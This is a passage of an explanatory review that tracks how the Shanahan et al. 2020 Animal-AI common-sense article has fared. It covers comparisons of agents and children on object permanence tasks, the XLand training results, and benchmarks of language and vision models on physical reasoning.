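The tests may have been unfair, or the controls too clumsy for anyone. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), which Shanahan, Crosby, Beyret and Cheke all worked on, checked this by giving 40 of the tasks, four from each level, to 52 children aged 6 to 10, who played online at home. The researchers compared their scores with those of 30 of the 2019 entries, after dropping children and agents that did badly on the first level.

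On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the two easiest levels, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks. Both groups found tool use hard. The children's overall scores correlated more strongly with video game experience than with age, so the test partly measured skill with the controls.

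The agents had trouble with changes that should not have mattered. They did much worse at simply going to food when the walls, floor and ceiling were different colours. Trrrrr coped with the new colours. It also did well when the food was inside a Y-shaped fence, but very poorly when it and the food swapped places. A child who can walk round a fence in one direction can generally do it in the other.

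The comparison was uneven in some respects. The children had twice as long for each task, because they react more slowly and were watching a small screen, and they could improve as they played. The agents received their speed as numbers, which may be why the two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, beat the average child on some tasks with the lights out. Overall, each scored higher than about a fifth of the children. The children's extra time makes the exact size of the gap uncertain, but it does not explain why repainting a wall would make an agent perform worse.

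### Is it object permanence that is missing?

An agent that fails to find hidden food may not know that the food still exists, may have forgotten where it went, or may be unable to get up a ramp to reach it. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* that a single failure doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers need results from other tasks that require the same memory or the same climbing, but with the food in view.

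*Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues, 2022) introduced O-PIAAGETS, a set of tests with over 13,000 arrangements. Burden and colleagues tested their statistical method on 30 simulated agents. Half of the team chose the agents' abilities, and the other half had to infer them. The method described about three quarters of the agents correctly, but it did not identify the "fraudsters", such as an agent that just goes to where it last saw the food.

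Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used three kinds of task from the set:

- In the cup task, food drops into one of three walled areas, and the agent must choose a ramp and climb in. It cannot climb out again. In the control version the walls are transparent or missing.
- In the grid task, food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. In the control version the holes are shallow, so the food stays in view.
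- In the chick task, modelled on an experiment with young chicks, food rolls to one side of the arena and ends up behind a wall. Sometimes the lights go out before it is clear which way the food is going. In the control version it remains visible at the end.

Using several kinds of task exposes simple strategies that work on only some of them. An agent that searches where it last saw the food can pass the cup and grid tasks, but it fails when there is a blackout. Always looking behind the biggest wall can get an agent through many chick tasks, but it doesn't help with three equal cups or holes in a floor.

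Thirty children aged 4 to 7 took part in early 2023. The trained agents were five versions of PPO and five of Dreamer-v3, the model-based algorithm, each trained on a different mixture of tasks. Other agents moved at random, and one followed fixed rules for approaching food, avoiding red zones and going round walls. The rule-following agent had no memory, so it could not have object permanence.

The children passed 73.6% of their tasks overall, the rule-follower 42.8% and the best trained agent, Dreamer 3, 20.2%. The separate scores are more useful than these totals, which are not quite comparable. The agents played 4,202 tasks and each child at most 51, and more than a third of the agents' tasks were cup tasks with hidden food, on which the agents did especially badly.

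| Percentage passed | Cup: visible | Cup: hidden | Grid: visible | Grid: hidden | Chick: visible | Chick: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Rule-follower | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Dreamer 3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Random agents | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

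The cup task shows almost nothing about object permanence in the trained agents, because they usually failed even when the food stayed in view. None of the ten passed more than 6.5% of those visible versions. The random agents did better, and Dreamer 3 had even trained on those versions. An agent that can't get food it can see has some more basic problem. The children passed their one visible cup task only about half the time, so the ramps and walls were probably awkward for them too.

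The grid task is weaker evidence than it looks. Dreamer 3 did as well as the children when it could see the food and hardly better than chance when it could not. But it had trained on the visible versions and not the hidden ones, so the drop from 70% to 6% combines the effect of hiding the food with the effect of a new task. The rule-follower, which has no training, shows a similar drop because it has no memory.

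On the chick task, Dreamer 3 found hidden food well above chance without having trained on that version. The rule-follower, which has no memory, passed more than twice as many of the same tests, so Dreamer 3's success isn't clear evidence of object permanence. Dreamer 4, which had trained on a sample of tasks with hiding, did about equally poorly whether or not the food was hidden.

Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence. This is right, but it is harder to say that the trained agents failed because they lacked it, since several had lost even the basic skills. The first version of Dreamer, trained only on basic tasks, passed 80% of them. The other four agents trained on those tasks and harder ones, and passed between 9% and 18% of the basic tasks. This looks like catastrophic forgetting, or like too little training for so many different tasks,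 as no agent had more than 10 million steps.

### A newer algorithm on the old tests

The 2025 journal paper on the current version of the arena, also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, reports results for Dreamer-v3 and PPO on the full set of 900 tests. Despite its record in Minecraft, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition, just ahead of a rule-following agent in 27th place. PPO would have come 61st, one place below an agent that acted at random.

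They had an advantage over the 2019 entrants because their training included one of the three variants of every task. They had therefore practised a third of the tests, and the rest were similar. But each trained for only 25 million steps, compared with 70 million for Trrrrr. They started with the easiest level and added one level at a time. According to the paper, more training and a better curriculum could improve the results, so 25th place is a poor guide to the best that Dreamer-v3 can do.

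The PPO result is perhaps more informative. Trrrrr and ironbar finished first and second with customised forms of PPO, while another version would have finished almost last. Ironbar had only 20 million steps, so the amount of training can't fully explain the difference. Much of it presumably came from the agents' practice tasks and how their designers adapted the algorithm, both of which Shanahan and colleagues had said would matter.

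A smaller experiment in the same paper also supports Shanahan and colleagues on curricula. The agent had to press a button to release food, as rats do with a lever. Some agents started right in front of the button, where they were likely to hit it by accident, and were later moved further away. With the same two million steps, Dreamer-v3 did significantly better after this graded training than after practising only the final task. PPO never learned to press the button without graded training. With it, PPO solved some versions of the task, but not reliably more often than chance.

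### Did anyone try the training advice at scale?

The article recommended giving agents long experience of rich and varied worlds, and tens of millions of training steps in a small arena is far from that. DeepMind's XLand, introduced in July 2021, came much closer. Software generates the landscapes and goals of this 3D world, and the choice of training tasks changes to match what the agent can currently learn from. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds over 200 billion steps, 8,000 times as many steps as Dreamer-v3 had on the Animal-AI tests.

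These agents could then play games they had never trained on, including hand-written versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. DeepMind reported that they earned at least some reward on all the computer-generated test tasks except a few that people could not do either. Earning some reward is easier than solving a task, but it is still transfer of a kind that the agents of 2019 rarely showed.

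In January 2023 DeepMind followed this with AdA, an agent trained in a larger version of XLand to apply what it learned from its first attempts at a task to later attempts. On unfamiliar tasks it improved within a few minutes, about as fast as people did, without further changes to its network. This fits the article's requirement of success within a few trials better than any of the Animal-AI results.

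The XLand results are good evidence that training on many varied tasks produces agents that adapt, but weaker evidence that those agents have any particular concept. The unseen tasks came from the same world as the training tasks, with the same physics, and an agent can succeed at hide and seek for many reasons. To find out whether such an agent has object permanence, researchers would have to give it something like the cup and grid tasks, with their controls. The 2025 paper compares eleven environments and lists only XLand as not freely available, so outside researchers can't easily run such tests.

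DeepMind's later agents moved away from the article's order of learning. SIMA, from March 2024, learned to follow conversational instructions in commercial video games. SIMA 2, from November 2025, completed more tasks than SIMA in games that neither had trained on. Its designers built it around Gemini, a language model that had learned from an enormous amount of text before they put it into a 3D world.

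## How has the paper figured in the debate over language models?

Only two sentences of the 2020 article are about language models. Shanahan and colleagues wrote that even the most powerful models trained purely on text, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, struggled with common sense inferences that people find straightforward. They called the lack of grounding in such systems "an insuperable barrier to their ever fully matching humans in this respect", though they qualified the claim with "arguably".

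Shanahan and his colleagues called an agent's understanding grounded if it came from the agent's own interaction with a world, even a simulated one. They acknowledged that this stretches the term, which usually applies to symbols. A system has grounded the word "cup" in the usual sense if it can connect the word to cups. A model trained on captioned photographs may therefore have some grounding in the usual sense but none in theirs.

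The claim is also limited to whether systems trained on text alone can fully match people, so a model could become very good at common sense questions without refuting it. The evidence for GPT-3's weakness came from OpenAI's own paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which gave the example of asking whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

### What became of the tests in words

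Winograd schemas, the article's example of a language-based test, were already losing their value when it appeared. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues report that by 2019 several systems built on language models, with extra training on similar problems, had scored above 90%. Davis and his co-author Gary Marcus, two of whose works the 2020 article cites, are well-known sceptics about AI's grasp of common sense, so they had no motive to exaggerate the result. They did not conclude that the systems had common sense, and a program can resolve many of the schemas' ambiguous pronouns from word statistics.

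The leading models now take images as well as text, so their performance can neither refute nor confirm a claim about text alone. Researchers can still ask whether a model can learn about everyday objects and space from text and pictures that people have made, without acting in a world itself.

### Who has cited the article, and for what

Three works that cite the article show some of the ways readers have used it. In their OECD chapter on AI in the workplace, Cheke, Halina and Crosby cite it as a source for their list of abilities. They also cite it to support the claims that AI systems fail when conditions differ slightly from their training and that tools to test most of the listed abilities in AI are lacking. They apply the list to jobs. A robot carer, for example, would need object permanence to retrieve a hearing aid that had fallen out of sight.

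Shanahan and colleagues also extend the idea to office software, where windows and pictures can be moved or can cover each other. They argue that an AI would need at least common sense about such objects to switch from PowerPoint to Google Slides without retraining. Language models now operate ordinary software from screenshots without first being trained in a simulated world. Either the models picked up enough of this common sense from text and images, or the work required less of it than Shanahan and colleagues supposed.

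Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, cite the article for the idea that intelligent behaviour rests on implicit knowledge of objects, space and causality. They criticise AI benchmarks for testing one piece of this knowledge at a time and supplying the rest ready-made. For instance, a system may have to predict whether two objects will collide after the objects have already been picked out of the scene for it. They also observe that researchers who give a language model a body do so only after the training that supplied its knowledge. This point is close to the article's argument about learning, but they do not cite the article for it.

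The third work is *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, in which Matteo Mecattaf, Ben Slater and colleagues tested language models in the Animal-AI Environment. They cite the article twice, both times when discussing kinds of ability, such as using tools and reasoning about causes. On the debate over whether a system without a body can understand the physical world, they instead cite a 2010 work by Shanahan.

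These passages cite the article mostly for its list of abilities and sometimes for its complaint about missing tests. None cites it to support the claim that agents should learn in a simulated world before they learn language. Cheke co-wrote all three works, so they don't show that the article influenced researchers outside her circle.

The method has spread a little further than the article itself. *CheeseBench* (2026) tests language models on versions of published rodent experiments, with reward as the only feedback, and credits the Animal-AI Testbed with pioneering such tests. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, a 2025 comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz also recommend applying the methods of animal research to AI, but they do not cite the 2020 article.

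The paper's examples are useful for judging tests of language models. Early experimenters concluded that dogs lack object permanence because the dogs failed the small-cup version of the invisible displacement test. The cup was distracting them, and other tests now suggest that dogs do have object permanence. Similarly, language models have trouble adding large numbers partly because of how their software splits a number into chunks, and splitting from right to left greatly improves their answers. The opposite mistake is to credit a subject with too much ability, as people did with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from his owner.

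### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three leading models of mid-2024. Each model had three tries at the 40 Testbed tasks that the children had played. The models had no training in the arena, but a written prompt explained the game, including which objects were dangerous, which ones the agent could push, and roughly how far a given move would take it.

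At each turn, the model received a picture of the scene and its current reward and health, then wrote a short script. The command "Go(10)" moved the agent forward by about ten times its own width, and "Turn(-90)" turned it 90 degrees to the left. The command "Think" let the model describe the scene and plan in words before moving. The software then ran the script and sent back a new picture. Within a task, the model had access to all its earlier pictures and scripts.

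The models passed some tasks on the two easiest levels, which involve reaching food and choosing the better reward. Their performance dropped quickly after that, though they occasionally succeeded on later levels, including object permanence. They did not outperform the ten best entries from 2019 on any level, and matched them on several only because both groups did badly. The children did better than the models on every level, although the two groups' ranges of scores overlapped on four of the ten.

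The children had seen a two-minute video about the game before playing. To give the models something similar, Mecattaf and colleagues added a worked example with pictures to the prompt and repeated the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on two levels, Gemini got worse on two, and Claude got slightly worse on one and better on another. Each model had only twelve trials per level, so one trial changes the score by more than eight percentage points, and these shifts could easily be noise.

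The setup probably lowered the models' scores in several ways:

- **One picture per script.** A model that turned the agent right round never saw food that it passed halfway. This is especially damaging on object permanence tasks. If food rolls behind a wall while a script is running, the model doesn't see it go, and then its failure to look there is no evidence about object permanence.
- **Coarse controls.** The children and the 2019 agents could choose a new action at every step. The models often lined up almost correctly, just missed the food, and had to turn round and try again.
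- **A cap of 30 scripts per task.** Mecattaf and colleagues set this limit to save money. It hurt the models most where there was a lot of food to collect or where they needed many small adjustments.
- **No learning between tasks.** The children could improve over the 40 tasks, but the models started each one afresh, again because of the cost.

Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and suggest that on some tasks steering may have been harder than the cognitive challenge. The children's lead is therefore good evidence that the models could not use what they knew in this arena with these controls, but weaker evidence that they lacked the knowledge. There is no known rerun with newer models, and results from mid-2024 models are a poor guide to how current ones would perform.

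### Answering questions about a scene

Tests made up only of questions avoid the steering problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, developed starting from ones that some leading model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

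One sample question asks how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them, and another asks what colour certain letters are in a neon sign. Neither takes much common sense as the article uses the term. Only 16 of the 544 questions concern everyday physics, such as gravity and object permanence, so the overall scores are very weak evidence of how well models understand it. The scores do suggest that when the best models fail an easy question, they have usually misread a picture.

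A test by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, does more to separate models' knowledge from their visual perception. It uses Piaget's conservation tasks. In one such task, someone pours water into a glass of a different shape and the subject says whether the amount has changed. Luo and colleagues filmed 192 scenes in which the quantity stayed the same and 192 matching scenes in which it changed. They showed frames from these videos to 112 models and asked questions with three possible answers each.

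Most models did only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing, and the best reached about 69%. Six people averaged 98%. Models that did well when the quantity stayed the same tended to do badly when it changed, because they were biased towards answering "the same" in both cases. Of the 112 models, 82 got both answers right in fewer than 10% of the matched pairs, compared with about 11% expected from independent guesses.

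Luo and colleagues then replaced the frames with blank white images. On questions where "the same" was correct, the models gave that answer 86% of the time, compared with about 60% with the real frames. They had apparently learned from text that pouring water doesn't change how much there is, but could not tell from the pictures whether anything else had happened. One would expect roughly this weakness if the models' knowledge were poorly grounded. However, the three best models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all date from 2025 and have newer successors, so the results don't fully justify the word "cannot" in the paper's title.

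Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide between still pictures and changing scenes in an earlier test, *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* The leading models of early 2025 compared the sizes of objects about as well as people, scoring 92% to 100% against people's 93%. They predicted the outcomes of collisions and slides correctly only 60% to 79% of the time. None scored above 70% on tasks that required combining several views of a scene, while people scored over 90%. Models also tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones, which resembles the trouble the 2019 agents had with repainted walls.

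*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 wrong answers to intuitive questions about images. It attributes 53% of them to perception, only 5% to abstract reasoning, and 41% to failures to infer something that the image implies but does not show. These failures of inference are much closer to what Shanahan and colleagues meant by common sense.

### Acting on a screen

The article defines common sense by behaviour, so a test that requires a model to act comes closer to its concerns. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 puzzles that a player solves by clicking and dragging in a web browser. In one, the player has to get a sofa round the corner of a corridor. The model receives a new screenshot after each action and there is no time limit, so it can detect and correct mistakes. The table compares people with GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 16 models tested.

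| Percentage solved | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations, such as containment and support | 97.3 | 72.0 |
| Imagining a rotation, fold or cut | 92.0 | 85.3 |
| Moving objects and correcting by eye | 93.3 | 85.3 |
| Planning several steps ahead | 93.3 | 76.0 |
| Following or predicting events over time | 94.7 | 52.0 |
| All puzzles | 94.1 | 74.1 |

GPT-6 Astra comes fairly close to people when it can move something, look at the result and try again. It is much weaker at following events over time, and it trails them by 25 points on spatial relations, which include two of the article's basic concepts, containment and support. The strongest models failed mostly because they misread the screen, even when the screenshot showed the result of their own last action. Clicking on a web page is very different from moving through a room, so these scores can't replace a new Animal-AI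 test.

Ding and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 worked solutions, which raised its success rate from 1.6% to 33.1%. By the article's standard this doesn't count as transfer, because the model had practised other versions of the same 125 puzzles. But the model also improved on seven outside benchmarks, gaining 9.9 points on questions about videos of real rooms. This supports Shanahan and colleagues' view that practice at acting improves a system's grasp of space. The result goes against their preferred order, since the model had learned language first. The model also learned by copying correct solutions, not by trial and error.

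Evidence from simulated homes is older and less favourable to the models. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025), agents built on language models struggled with tasks that were based on early childhood development and combined demands such as understanding objects and space. Rutar and colleagues describe a test of 18 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on household tasks. The models did well on simple tasks but much worse when success depended on how objects were arranged. We can't infer from either result how the models of late 2026 would do.

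### Learning by watching

Some models learn about the physical world from video, without reading about it or acting in it. Quentin Garrido, Nicolas Ballas and colleagues studied one of these, Meta's V-JEPA, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). V-JEPA learns by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos. The researchers adapted a method from infant research. They showed the model pairs of scenes, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing while behind a screen, and checked which scene produced the larger prediction error.

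In tests of object permanence and of whether objects keep their shape, V-JEPA's errors were reliably larger for impossible scenes than for possible ones. Models that predicted individual pixels and language models that take video did little better than chance. Versions of V-JEPA trained on just one week of distinct footage still scored above chance.

Shanahan and colleagues had written that predictive models would have to work at a more abstract level than pixels, and this result supports that claim. It gives less support to their case for learning through interaction, because V-JEPA learned only by watching. But producing a large prediction error when an object vanishes is very different from going to look for the object. A video model would need a way to choose actions before anyone could give it the article's tests.

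### Shanahan's later work

Shanahan has written about language models several times since 2020, mostly about how people should describe them. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he observed that many tasks that demand intelligence in humans can be reduced to predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) if the model is good enough. The 2020 article was less optimistic about what can be learned from text.

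In the same paper, he warned against saying that a bare language model "knows" or "believes" things, because it cannot check its words against the world. He thought such terms would be more fitting for systems that can see, or that control a robot, though such a robot would still have learned language very differently from a child. Some readers took him to mean that language models are only next-word predictors. He rejected that reading in a short note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), explaining that his subject was the use of words.

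These papers neither withdraw nor repeat the 2020 claim about an insuperable barrier. They still treat embodiment as important, but mainly for deciding when it makes sense to speak of belief. Shanahan's later argument does not depend on whether the 2020 prediction comes true, because a language model could answer every common sense question correctly and still not qualify as having beliefs.
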